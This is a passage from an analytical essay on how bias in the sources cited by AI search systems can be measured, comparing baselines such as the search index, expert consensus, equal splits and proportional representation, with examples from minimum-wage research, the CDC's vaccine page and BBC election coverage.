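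This measure favors engines that return typical results. If page 2 is the best page on the subject, engine 1 still gets a worse score for finding it. The score also depends on what else is in the pool. If two more websites join and copy engine 3's results, engine 3's bias drops to 0.023 and the bias of the other two original engines rises to 0.248, although none of the three has changed its results.

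Something like this may have happened when Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi tested 16 search engines. AOL Search, Google, Netscape and Yahoo had low bias scores, but AOL, Netscape and Yahoo all bought search results from Google in the early 2000s, so their agreement with one another was weak evidence of fairness. Hirate and colleagues instead attribute the differences in scores mainly to the size of each engine's index. Both explanations could be right, and neither would mean that a low score indicates better sources.

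Vaughan and Thelwall's more basic objection was that a pool can reveal bias in one engine only if the pool itself is unbiased. The engines they studied all covered American sites best, and adding engines with the same bias would not correct it. Pooling is better at detecting an engine that departs from its rivals, for example by hiding a competitor's website.

Search engines may also agree on few results. In a 2005 comparison using 12,570 queries, only 1.1% of first-page results appeared on all four engines. *Evaluating search engines and defining a consensus implementation* (2018) built a consensus score from nine engines, giving more weight to positions that attract more clicks. It concluded that the score shows whether an engine agrees with the others, not which engine is best, and that users may well prefer an engine far from the consensus.

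### Equal access to every page

Retrievability, which dates from 2008, measures how easily people can reach each document through a particular search engine. Azzopardi and Vinay (2024), in *Accessibility in Information Retrieval*, borrow the idea from transport planning, where researchers measure how many jobs or shops people can reach from a given place. A query is like a bus route, and a document far down the results is like a distant stop. In simplified notation, the retrievability of document *d* is

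r(d) = Σ o(q) · f(k(d, q))

with the sum taken over all queries *q*. The term o(q) is the probability that someone enters the query, and k(d, q) is the document's rank in the results. In the simplest version, *f* is 1 if the document appears within the first *c* results and 0 otherwise. Another version uses 1/k^β, so that a document counts for less the further down it appears.

Suppose people search for "minimum wage employment effects" half the time, "minimum wage job losses" 30% of the time and "minimum wage history" 20% of the time. With a cut-off of ten results, a page that ranks fourth, twelfth and third for these queries has a retrievability of 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7. Real studies need far more queries. *Algorithmic Bias* (Wilkie and Azzopardi, 2017) used more than 450,000 two-word queries for each of its three document collections.

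They summarise the inequality between documents with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. If *n* documents are in order from the least to the most retrievable, and rᵢ is the score of the document in position *i*, then

G = Σ (2i − n − 1) rᵢ / (n Σ rᵢ)

Four documents with retrievability scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 have a Gini coefficient of 0.4. The coefficient is 0 if every document is equally retrievable, and close to 1 in a large collection if people can retrieve only one document.

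Perfect equality scores zero on this scale, but Azzopardi and Vinay do not insist on it as a goal. They expect a website's entry page to be easier to find than its other pages, and they want spam to be hard to find. Wilkie and Azzopardi found that better-performing search settings tended to make relevant documents more retrievable than irrelevant ones. Tuning an engine this way is likely to increase inequality across the whole collection. But earlier studies had often found that lower inequality went with better results, so high inequality can still be a warning sign, for instance that an engine may be favouring long documents whatever they contain.

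Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025), in *T-Retrievability*, tried to separate harmful inequality from the kind that good ranking produces. Using about 100,000 real Bing queries and 8.8 million passages, they calculated the Gini coefficient within each of 5,000 groups of related queries. Across the whole collection, the SPLADE model was the most equal of the five tested, with a coefficient of 0.39. Averaged over the groups, it was the least equal, at 0.31. An auditor could therefore reverse the verdict on SPLADE by changing which documents are expected to compete with one another.

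Studies of AI search also use the Gini coefficient, but usually to measure how unevenly citations are spread over websites. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) reports an average of 0.715 for shopping and other commercial topics, ranging from 0.671 for Perplexity to 0.782 for Google's AI Mode. *Synthetic Sources?* reports 0.68 for its four systems combined, but counts only the 7,675 domains cited at least once. Adding a million domains that could have been cited but weren't would raise that figure to 0.998. Neither 0.68 nor 0.998 would be evidence of bias unless the domains deserved equal shares, and few people think a personal blog should supply as many medical citations as a health ministry.

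One weakness of using the index as a baseline is that a page can be in the index and still be almost impossible to retrieve. Many newer systems convert queries and documents into lists of numbers called embeddings, and return the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) shows that researchers can use embeddings to predict which material such a system will have trouble retrieving, before the material enters an index.

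### When most of the pages are out of date

An index keeps old pages alongside new ones. This matters when experts change their minds quickly, as they did about the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026.

The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. Researchers have used this assumption to derive many results about which problems are hard.

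On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false, along with a computer-checked version. Two days later, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Leaving out constants, the new algorithm takes about 2^(n · log log n / √log n) steps. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*. Fortnow wrote that it was "safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast". Anthropic published its own proof, and other researchers posted simpler ones within days. Cook (2026) reported another simplification a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

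The older pages stayed online. Suppose an index holds 5,000 pages about the hypothesis, and 250 of them report the refutation. An AI that drew ten of these pages at random would miss the refutation about 60% of the time. An AI that cited Fortnow's post, two of the new proofs and one older introduction would be far more useful to someone asking whether the hypothesis is true. But 75% of its sources would report the refutation, compared with 5% of the index, which is a source skew of 70 percentage points. Even if nobody published another outdated page, writers would have to add 4,500 pages reporting the refutation to match the number that don't report it.

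Some of the older pages are still correct. A page that says "if the hypothesis is true, this problem is hard" remains true, and Fortnow points out that the problem may be hard even if the hypothesis is false. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) calculates that one version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. So somebody who wants to know how long a real 3-SAT program will take could still rely on an older page.

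An auditor could correct the baseline by counting only pages written after October 26. But to choose that date, the auditor would have to know that the proof settled the question, and would learn that from complexity theorists, not from the page count.

### Sunstein's criticism and a reply

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised a similar assumption in American constitutional law. In *Lochner's Legacy* (1987), he argued that the Supreme Court had once treated the existing distribution of wealth and legal rights as a neutral starting point, so that leaving it alone seemed impartial and changing it seemed partisan. He called this "status quo neutrality" in *The Partial Constitution* (1993). He objected that the existing distribution was partly a product of law, since wages and wealth depend on the rules of property and contract.

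Two minimum wage cases illustrate the point. In 1923 the Court struck down a minimum wage for women in Washington, D.C., and described it as forcing employers to support poor workers. In 1937 it upheld a similar law in Washington State and said low wages were in effect a subsidy to "unconscionable employers", because the public had to make up the difference. The first decision took market wages as the baseline, and the second took a living wage. Legal historians have questioned whether the earlier judges reasoned as Sunstein says, but his point about baselines doesn't depend on the history.

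Sunstein's argument applies fairly well to search indexes, though he was not writing about them. The number of indexed pages on each side of a question depends on who could afford to publish, which sites others linked to, who blocked the crawlers and who signed a licence. A company that tells its AI to match the index has decided to pass those influences on to the user. That may be reasonable, but the company can't defend it by saying it made no choice.

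The reply is that people can measure from a baseline without endorsing it. Economists who set the 2015 price level at 100 are not claiming that prices were fair that year. Similarly, an auditor can report that the share of pages about job losses is 20 percentage points higher among the pages a model cites than among the pages it received, without judging whether the pages it received were a good selection. This seems right, so source skew is worth measuring even against an index that nobody would defend as fair.

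The reply no longer works once someone uses the measurement as a target. If an AI company trained its model to have no skew relative to the index, the model would learn to cite fewer pages about the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and more pages that still treat it as an open conjecture.

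## Should sources follow expert consensus?

Someone who asks whether the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true would want to know what complexity theorists think, however many outdated pages there are. Under the expert-consensus baseline, which generalises from such cases, an AI's sources on a factual question should reflect what the people best placed to know believe, even if most pages say otherwise.

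The main argument for this baseline is that most people cannot check the evidence themselves. Koehler (2016) points out in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* that the public lacks the time, knowledge and access to evaluate research on vaccines or the minimum wage. People therefore rely on experts and mostly learn what experts think from journalists, though AI search systems now do part of that job.

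In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet gave a mathematical reason to trust majorities. Suppose 11 experts each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and form their views independently. The majority will then be right about 92% of the time. But if ten of them copy the eleventh, the majority will be right only 70% of the time. And if each independent expert has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 25% of the time. A consensus is therefore good evidence only if its members know the subject and have examined the evidence for themselves.

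An answer can follow expert consensus without citing each side in proportion to its support among experts. One review can summarise 40 studies, so an answer that cites the review and one dissenting paper may represent expert opinion better than one that cites ten newspaper articles in the right proportions. This makes the consensus baseline harder to audit than the index, because the auditor has to judge how the answer uses its sources as well as count them.

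### Ways to measure a consensus

The most direct method is to ask specialists. The University of Chicago's IGM panel regularly asks economists at leading American universities whether they agree with policy statements. Koehler used four of its results, given here as percentages of the economists who expressed a view.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93 | 5 | 2 |
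| Letting taxis charge more at busy times raises consumer welfare | 86 | 10 | 4 |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US median wages | 40 | 35 | 24 |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38 | 27 | 36 |

Even a clear survey result can hide what people disagree about. One economist who rejected the taxi statement commented that the policy was probably good but some people would lose from it. The economist seems to have objected to the word "welfare" rather than the policy.

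Researchers can also measure consensus by counting publications. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues classified the abstracts of almost 12,000 papers on climate change. About 97% of those that took a position on the cause of recent warming attributed it to humans, but roughly two-thirds took no position. Authors seldom restate what everyone in their field accepts, so the abstracts that took no position are hard to interpret. Published papers may also be an unrepresentative sample of the research. David Card and Alan Krueger argued in 1995 that published studies of the minimum wage showed signs of a bias toward statistically significant job losses. An AI whose sources matched the published literature would have reproduced that bias.

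Systematic reviews collect the studies on a question and weigh them by quality, so a large, careful study counts for more than a small, poor one. They take a long time to produce and often conclude only that the evidence is insufficient. Statements by official bodies are easier to find and cite. Some, such as the reports of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), summarise the work of many specialists, but a government can change what its own agency publishes.

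Surveys, paper counts and the IPCC all support the same conclusion about human-caused climate change, so it hardly matters which one an auditor uses. But on the minimum wage, an auditor who relied on the 1995 literature might have expected most sources to report job losses, while one who relied on the panel's answers would expect an almost even split.

### False balance

Journalists often try to give both sides of a dispute roughly equal attention. Critics call this false balance when nearly all the experts are on one side. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) measured how common it was in American coverage of climate change. It analysed a sample of 636 from the 3,543 news stories about global warming found in four leading newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, from 1988 to 2002.

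In the sample, 340 stories covered whether humans were contributing to the warming. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations explained everything. Another 35% presented both sides but emphasised the human contribution, 6% presented only the case for a human contribution, and 6% emphasised doubts about it. In the two years before 1990, most coverage emphasised the human contribution, but balanced stories became common from 1990.

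Boykoff and Boykoff defined bias as divergence from the scientific consensus, which they took mainly from the IPCC, so they counted the balanced stories as biased. But they thought the 35% of stories that presented both sides and emphasised one came closest to the science, so their standard allowed newspapers to include sceptics.

The count measures what newspapers printed but doesn't show what readers concluded from it. *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), on the blog Inkstain, objected that, according to surveys, the American public already accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate. This is a fair objection to the claim that balance misled people about the climate, but a weaker one to the claim that it misled them about how many scientists agree. The *Consensus Handbook* (2024) reports that people on average think about 67% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing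 global warming, when the true figure is 97%. Only 13% of Americans know that it is above 90%.

Koehler's experiments tested whether balance itself can cause such a misperception. In the first three, online participants saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews ten unnamed films had each received, and estimated each film's overall score out of 100 on a review website. Critics had mostly praised five of the films and disagreed about the other five. Some participants also read an excerpt from each film's most positive review and one from its most negative, labelled as such.

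These excerpts made people slightly worse at telling the two groups of films apart. In the third experiment, participants who saw only the counts rated the praised films 35 points higher on average than the others, while those who also read the opposing excerpts rated them 31 points higher. In the first two experiments the gap shrank by about a point or less, although Koehler's standardised measure still showed a statistically significant difference. The effect on perceived agreement was much larger, with people who read the opposing excerpts rating the critics' agreement about one standard deviation lower than the counts-only group did. A third group, who read two typical reviews of each film, perceived more agreement than the counts-only group. An AI that cites only typical experts might therefore make a field look more united than it is.

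In the fourth experiment, which used the economists, each of 393 participants saw the percentages for one of the four statements, and some also read a comment from an economist on each side. They then rated how far the panel agreed, estimated the chance that two randomly chosen members would share an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 similar economists would agree with the statement. Anyone could work out the correct chance from the percentages. It was about 87% for the carbon tax and 35% for the minimum wage.

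The paired comments considerably lowered perceived agreement on the carbon tax and taxi fares, where the panel largely agreed, but made little difference on the two issues that divided the panel. Readers of the comments were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough on the carbon tax and taxi fares to guide government policy. Whether the percentages came before or after the comments did not affect perceived agreement.

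Koehler's participants knew exactly how many experts were on each side, so a label such as "most economists disagree" would probably not cancel the effect of a prominent dissenter. But his participants had the comments in front of them, whereas many people who use an AI never open its links, and a citation at the end of a sentence may affect them less than a quotation would. He also chose topics on which few participants would have had strong opinions.

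### The vaccine page

In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began to publicly disagree with most of the relevant experts about vaccines and autism. Its website had long stated that studies had found no link between the two. On November 19 the agency changed the page at the direction of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., according to KRDO. CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* now calls the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research has not ruled out that infant vaccines contribute to autism.

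The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk. KFF Health News reported that Senator Bill Cassidy, who cast a decisive committee vote for Kennedy's confirmation, had said he got a promise that the CDC would not remove such statements. An AI that read only the heading could cite the page for the opposite of the argument in its text.

For the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, the text concedes that official reviews found strong evidence of no association with autism, but it criticises the underlying studies. For the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine, it cites reviews from 2012, 2014 and 2021 that found too little evidence to accept or reject a causal link. It then claims that no study supports the statement that any of the seven vaccines recommended in the first year of life does not cause autism. A health department spokesman told CBS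 News that the change reflected "transparency and gold standard science".

Medical societies replied the next day. The American College of Physicians' *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025) carries the names of 46 organisations, including the American Medical Association and the Autism Society of America. They called the idea that vaccines cause autism "outdated" and "disproven", and said more than 25 years of research around the world had found no link. In Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025), the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics counted more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries.

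The societies have a much stronger argument. A finding of insufficient evidence for one vaccine is a reason to describe the research on that vaccine precisely, but it is not evidence of harm. On its page, the CDC mentions a large Danish study that found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders from vaccines containing aluminium, but sets that result aside in favour of figures in the study's supplement, although the main result bears directly on several of the infant vaccines. The page also cites a 2010 study that linked the hepatitis B vaccine to autism in boys. The publisher retracted that study in May 2026 for "fundamental methodological flaws", according to NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*. The CDC edited the page in July but kept the reference. In August, *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour,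 2026) reported that Kennedy's own research programme had yet to produce evidence of a link.

Brown (2026) reported in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many pediatricians no longer send families to the CDC for vaccine advice. An AI that treats a government web address as a sign of reliability would still send them there. *Synthetic Sources?* found that AI systems cite government sites heavily, so this is a real risk.

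Little is known about how AI systems handled the changed page. CIDRAP News' *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes an audit that included questions about vaccines, but researchers ran it in February 2025, before the change. Wichita Liberty's *Updated*, a blog post researched with help from Anthropic's Claude, evaluated the page after the change and concluded that the old wording was accurate. One blogger's experience with one model is almost no evidence of which sources AI systems usually cite.

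A sensible AI would still cite the CDC's page when someone asks for the agency's current position. When someone asks whether vaccines cause autism, it should rely on the studies and reviews, and could mention that the page departs from them.

### Who counts as an expert?

The share of experts who hold a view depends on who is surveyed. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman asked more than 3,000 earth scientists whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. About 82% said yes. The figure was 97% among the 77 climate specialists who had published mostly on climate change in recent years, and 47% among economic geologists, who study mineral and fuel deposits. An auditor could therefore set the target share of sources anywhere from about half to nearly all by choosing which scientists to count.

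The climate specialists are the better choice for this question because they study it. But it can be hard to decide which specialism a question belongs to. Labour economists know about employment, for example, but people who run restaurants know how they respond to higher wages. Choosing experts can also be circular. If an AI company counted people as vaccine experts only if they believed vaccines were safe, it would be certain to find a consensus. The company can avoid this by choosing experts for their training and publications before looking at their opinions. An auditor can also report results for both a broad and a narrow group of experts, so that readers can see how much the choice matters.

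In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that a novice choosing between rival experts can compare their arguments, see whether other experts agree, and check their credentials, track records and any interests that might bias them. He warned that agreement among many experts adds little if they are all repeating one source. Signatures from 46 organisations are weaker evidence than 46 independent investigations would be, since most signatories probably relied on the same studies. The studies themselves are stronger evidence, because independent researchers in several countries reached the same result.

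An AI is like Goldman's novice, although it can read far more of the evidence. If it could evaluate that evidence better than the experts, it would have less reason to defer to them. But its users would then need a way to check its judgement, and a published consensus is one of the few checks they can look up.

### Values and divided fields

Boykoff and Boykoff also examined how newspapers covered what to do about global warming. Of 367 relevant stories, 78% gave roughly equal attention to different courses of action, from cautious and voluntary to urgent and mandatory. The researchers judged this coverage deficient because they thought scientists had agreed that immediate, mandatory action was necessary. Inkstain (2008) objected that the researchers had confused scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do.

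Inkstain was right about this. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming a policy would prevent, but they have no special authority on how much people today should pay to protect people in the future. The 78% is therefore much weaker evidence of bias than the 53%.

Defenders of expert consensus can reply that the standard applies only to the factual parts of a question. If someone asks whether to raise the minimum wage, the AI could rely on economists for the likely effect on jobs and draw on a wider range of sources about whether higher pay for some workers would justify job losses for others. But facts and value judgments cannot always be fully separated. The panel was asked whether it would become "noticeably harder" to find work, and economists who expect the same small loss of jobs could disagree about whether it is noticeable.

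On the minimum wage, 38% of the panel agreed, 27% were uncertain and 36% disagreed, so an AI has no consensus to follow, and presenting either side as settled would be a mistake. Choosing sources in the same proportions would also be difficult. Ten sources can't match the split exactly, and economists who are unsure about the minimum wage are probably less likely to write articles about it, so the middle group may be hard to cite. An AI could deal with both problems by citing the survey along with the best evidence on each side.

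### New fields and mistaken majorities

A new field may have few experts, and they may not have had time to check one another's work. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, and it later accepted that the virus could spread through the air. An AI that followed the official statement would have repeated a confident claim based on little research. Supporters of following consensus can reply that an AI should match the experts' confidence as well as their conclusions. If most of them are guessing, the AI should say so and give the date of the evidence. This works only if experts are candid about their uncertainty, and the WHO was not in its 2020 statement.

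Established fields can be wrong too. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Two Australian researchers, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, argued that a bacterium caused many ulcers. They were right, and won a Nobel Prize in 2005. An AI that cited only the majority view in 1984 would have left out their hypothesis.

An AI should not have sided with Marshall and Warren from the start, but it could still have cited their paper. Most people who challenge a medical consensus do not win Nobel Prizes, and a user in 1984 had no easy way to tell which challengers would. The AI could have given the majority view as the most likely one, cited the paper as a minority position, and explained what evidence might settle the matter. That would have helped a patient follow the best available advice and a researcher find the paper.

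Koehler's results show that including dissent, even when it is labelled, can distort readers' impression of expert opinion, but the effect depends on how the AI presents it. Koehler showed one comment from each side, even when 93% of the economists agreed and 2% disagreed. Nine sources on one side and one on the other would be closer to the actual split, though they would still give the dissenters five times their share. Koehler suggested that showing comments in proportion to expert opinion might reduce the distortion, but did not test it. He also cites an experiment on vaccines and autism in which figures on the consensus worked better alongside a photograph of scientists from the majority.

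A label may also inform people without persuading them. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* cites several studies in which telling people about the scientific consensus did not change their views on climate change or their support for policies to limit it. That would be a serious problem for a persuasion campaign, but an AI that accurately reports where experts stand has met the consensus standard even if the user remains unconvinced.

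Choosing which dissenters to cite is harder, because almost every scientific claim has an opponent somewhere on the web and an AI can't include them all. One reasonable test is whether a dissenter has published evidence that specialists thought worth examining. Marshall and Warren would soon have passed this test. The retracted hepatitis B study would once have passed it too, and an AI that cites the study now should report the retraction.

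## Should sources represent viewpoints in proportion, and in proportion to what?

An AI that follows expert consensus still has to decide how many sources to give each side when the experts disagree, as economists do about the minimum wage, or when the question is partly about values. An equal split gives every listed viewpoint the same share of the sources, while proportional representation matches each viewpoint's share to its support in a population, such as voters or economists.

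An equal split and proportional representation differ most when opinion is lopsided. Only 2% of the Chicago economists disagreed with the statement about the carbon tax. An equal split would give those dissenters half of the sources, while proportional representation would give them about one in fifty. On the minimum wage, which split the panel almost evenly, the two rules would give almost the same result. Someone who asks for "balanced" sources could mean either rule.

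### Which population?

In the invented example from the first section, a list of ten sources would be proportional to the indexed pages if six predicted job losses, to labour economists' views if four did, and to public opinion if five did. Asking for proportional sources therefore means little without specifying what they should be proportional to.

For questions of value, the general public is the obvious group whose views sources should reflect in proportion. Experts have no special authority on these questions, so there is a case for counting every adult's opinion equally. But surveys cover only the questions pollsters thought to ask, and the answers vary between countries. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) tests how well AI models reproduce the spread of answers in the World Values Survey and the Pew Global Attitudes Survey. Its main dataset has 2,088 questions and 28,763 question-country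 pairs, or about 14 countries per question. An AI company with customers in all of those countries would have about 14 different spreads of opinion to match for the same question.

Voters are easier to count, since elections produce exact totals. But people vote for parties, and a Labour voter may disagree with the party about the minimum wage.

Counting published sources lets an auditor include positions that no pollster has asked about and no party holds. It also gives the most weight to whoever publishes the most. The index is the extreme case, because it counts spam along with academic journals.

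Sources can represent each view in proportion to the number of specialists who hold it. This suits the factual part of a question, though the auditor still has to decide who the specialists are.

The last option is to represent viewpoints in proportion to how common they are among the people who ask the AI the question. Perhaps most people who ask whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment are employers, whose opinions differ from the public's. Only the AI company could estimate the askers' views, and a campaign group could shift the estimate by sending thousands of queries. Matching the askers' views also differs from following their informed preferences, since a café owner, for example, may want sources that challenge what most café owners believe.

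### Filling a list like a parliament

Even with an agreed population, five citations cannot exactly match shares of 58%, 29% and 13%. Election officials have the same difficulty when they convert votes into seats. In *Diversity by Proportionality*, Dang and Croft (2012) applied the Sainte-Laguë method, which New Zealand uses for its parliament, to search results. They treated each position in the results as a seat and each meaning or subtopic of the query as a party. They argued that if 90% of the pages about "java" concern the programming language and 10% the island, a list of ten should have nine pages on the language and one on the island.

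The method fills one slot at a time. Applied to viewpoints, it gives each one a score of

v / (2s + 1)

where *v* is the viewpoint's share of the population and *s* is the number of slots it already has. The viewpoint with the highest score gets the next slot. Its *s* then rises by one, which lowers its score and gives the others a better chance.

Suppose 58% of a population believes that a higher minimum wage reduces employment, 29% that it makes little difference and 13% that it increases employment. The table shows each viewpoint's score before the method fills each slot.

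| Slot | Reduces (58%) | Little difference (29%) | Increases (13%) | Slot goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 29 | 13 | Reduces |
| 2 | 19.3 | 29 | 13 | Little difference |
| 3 | 19.3 | 9.7 | 13 | Reduces |
| 4 | 11.6 | 9.7 | 13 | Increases |
| 5 | 11.6 | 9.7 | 4.3 | Reduces |

The three viewpoints end up with three slots, one slot and one slot. With only three slots in total, the process would stop after the third row and the 13% view would get none. That could easily happen, because some AI systems cite only two or three pages per answer.

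The choice of formula also affects the result. The D'Hondt method, which many parliaments use, divides by *s* + 1 instead, and would give the 13% view none of the five slots. *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods* (2016) notes that D'Hondt slightly favours large parties compared with Sainte-Laguë. In its example with ten seats and four parties, Sainte-Laguë gives the parties 1, 1, 4 and 4 seats, and D'Hondt gives them 0, 0, 4 and 6.

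Now suppose an auditor splits the largest viewpoint in two, because 30% of the population expects large job losses and 28% expects small ones. Under Sainte-Laguë, the first group gets two slots and the second gets one, so people who expect job losses still have three of the five. Under an equal split, their share of the sources rises from one third to half when the auditor lists four viewpoints instead of three, even though nobody has changed their mind about the minimum wage.

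Splitting a view into several can also change a proportional list. If the auditor divided the 58% into four views with 14.5% each, those four would take four of the five slots, and the 13% view would lose its only one. But this is a rounding effect that shrinks as the list gets longer, while the effect on an equal split remains however many sources there are. How someone lists the views therefore matters more under an equal split than under proportional representation, which depends mainly on whose views they count. Under an equal split, an advocate can gain citations without gaining supporters by persuading the auditor that their side holds two distinct positions.

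Dang and Croft used documents as their population, defining a subtopic's popularity as the percentage of related pages that cover it. A list that meets their definition therefore has the same mix of subtopics as the search engine's longer ranking, including any skew in that ranking. They tested the method on 98 queries and a collection of about 50 million web pages. Their test data did not show how popular each subtopic was, so they assumed that all the subtopics of a query were equally popular. In effect, they tested an equal split, so their results can't show whether proportional lists work better when the shares are unequal.

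The experiment is more informative about pages that belong to several subtopics. The simplest version of the method assigned each page to one subtopic. A more refined version, PM-2, lets one page fill parts of several seats, so a research review that gave equal space to job losses and to the absence of losses would fill half a seat for each. On a measure of proportionality with a maximum of 1, PM-2 scored 0.477, the simplest version 0.446 and the original search results 0.401. *Search Result Diversification with Guarantee of Topic Proportionality* (Sarwar, Addanki and colleagues, 2020) later reported a 5.5% gain over PM-2 on a standard measure of diversity.

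When the initial search missed some of the subtopics, both of Dang and Croft's versions still reserved slots for them and filled those slots with irrelevant pages. When the search found relevant pages for fewer than half of the subtopics, both versions made the results worse for more queries than they improved. An AI with a quota for each viewpoint could similarly cite a poor page because it was the only one available for that viewpoint.

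### Due weight and due impartiality

Wikipedia and the BBC have long used rules about how much attention each view should get, and neither uses a strictly equal or strictly proportional split.

Wikipedia's due weight rule says articles must represent the significant views published in reliable sources, in proportion to how prominent each view is in those sources. A view's popularity with the public doesn't count. Editors usually leave out the views of tiny minorities, except in articles about those views. When reputable sources contradict one another and are about equally prominent, editors describe both positions. In 2003 Jimmy Wales, one of Wikipedia's founders, suggested a rough test of how widely a view is held. Editors should be able to support a majority view from standard reference works, and to name prominent people who hold a significant minority view.

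Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other founder, wants to replace this rule. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, one of nine reform proposals, he argues that people with different worldviews disagree about which sources are reliable, so an encyclopedia that chooses its sources in advance is biased before anyone writes an article. He complains that the policy's warnings about false balance pick "winners and losers regardless of how views are found in the general population". In one of his examples, editors at first either banned mention of the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory or labelled it a conspiracy theory, although scientists were seriously discussing it by 2021.

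Sanger is right that an article's balance depends heavily on which sources count as reliable. Two encyclopedias could follow the same due-weight rule with different lists of approved newspapers and give opposite impressions of a political dispute. But Sanger accepts that Wikipedia can't represent every view, since "there are many cranks in the world", so his version also needs a test for which views are significant. If the test were support among the general public, a widespread false belief about vaccines would take up a large part of the article on vaccines.

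In Britain, the broadcasting regulator Ofcom requires "due impartiality" from the BBC and other broadcasters. *Section five* of its Broadcasting Code defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme, so broadcasters do not have to give every view equal time. On major controversies, they must include "an appropriately wide range of significant views" and give them due weight, in one programme or across several linked ones.

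Broadcasters' option of balancing viewpoints across several programmes would not suit AI search. A viewer who watches one side this week can watch the other next week, but many people read a single AI answer and stop. If an AI gave half its users sources from one side and the other half sources from the other, its sources would be balanced overall, but each user would still get a one-sided list.

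A dispute in June 2026 shows how much proportional representation depends on the population used to measure it. The BBC's debate programme *Question Time* held a special edition before a parliamentary by-election in Makerfield, in north-west England, and invited five of the 14 candidates. Restore Britain, a party that had registered only in March, complained that the BBC had left out its candidate even though the only local poll put her third. The table shows the share of the vote for the five invited parties and Restore Britain.

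| Party | 2024 election | May 2026 poll | On the panel? | June 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 45.2% | 43% | Yes | 54.8% |
| Reform UK | 31.8% | 40% | Yes | 34.5% |
| Conservative | 10.9% | 2% | Yes | 2.2% |
| Liberal Democrat | 6.8% | 4% | Yes | 0.4% |
| Green | 4.4% | 3% | Yes | 0.7% |
| Restore Britain | did not exist | 7% | No | 6.8% |

Ofcom's *Decision of the Election Committee on a complaint* (2026) rejected the complaint. Ofcom gives more weight to past elections than to polls, and only 25 people in this poll said they would vote for Restore Britain. Ofcom also repeated that due impartiality does not require balance "in any simple mathematical sense". Six days later, Restore Britain came third in the by-election, well ahead of three parties that had been on the panel (UK Parliament, *By-election for the constituency of Makerfield on 18 June 2026*).

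The result shows a weakness in counting past votes, because a party that registered in March 2026 could not have won any in 2024, however popular it had become. New ideas are at the same disadvantage when editors count published sources, since few people have had time to write about them. The result doesn't prove that the BBC's choice was unreasonable, because 25 supporters in one poll were weak evidence when the programme went out. Ofcom told broadcasters to keep new evidence of support under review, and repeated this in its *Note to Broadcasters* (2026) in July. Support is not the only criterion, as broadcasters must also consider covering parties with "significant views and perspectives".

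The BBC used past and current support to decide which parties to invite to the panel, then gave each one seat, although Labour had won ten times as many votes as the Greens in 2024. The Sainte-Laguë method, applied to those votes, would have given Labour two seats, Reform UK two and the Conservatives one. An AI could treat viewpoints as the BBC treated parties, by requiring a minimum level of support and then citing one good source for each view that reaches it.

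### Covering views or matching a population

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) draw a related distinction between language models in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. They call a model "Overton-pluralistic" if it presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name refers to the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They call a model "distributionally pluralistic" if it is as likely to give each answer as members of a chosen population are.

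These two ideas are not quite the same as equal split and proportional representation. Covering every reasonable view requires only that each one appears, so a list with eight sources for one view and one for each of two others would pass, as would an equal split. A model can also match a population over many answers without being proportional in any of them. If it gave the job-loss view alone in 58% of its answers, the no-difference view alone in 29% and the job-gain view alone in 13%, it would match the population, but no user would see more than one view.

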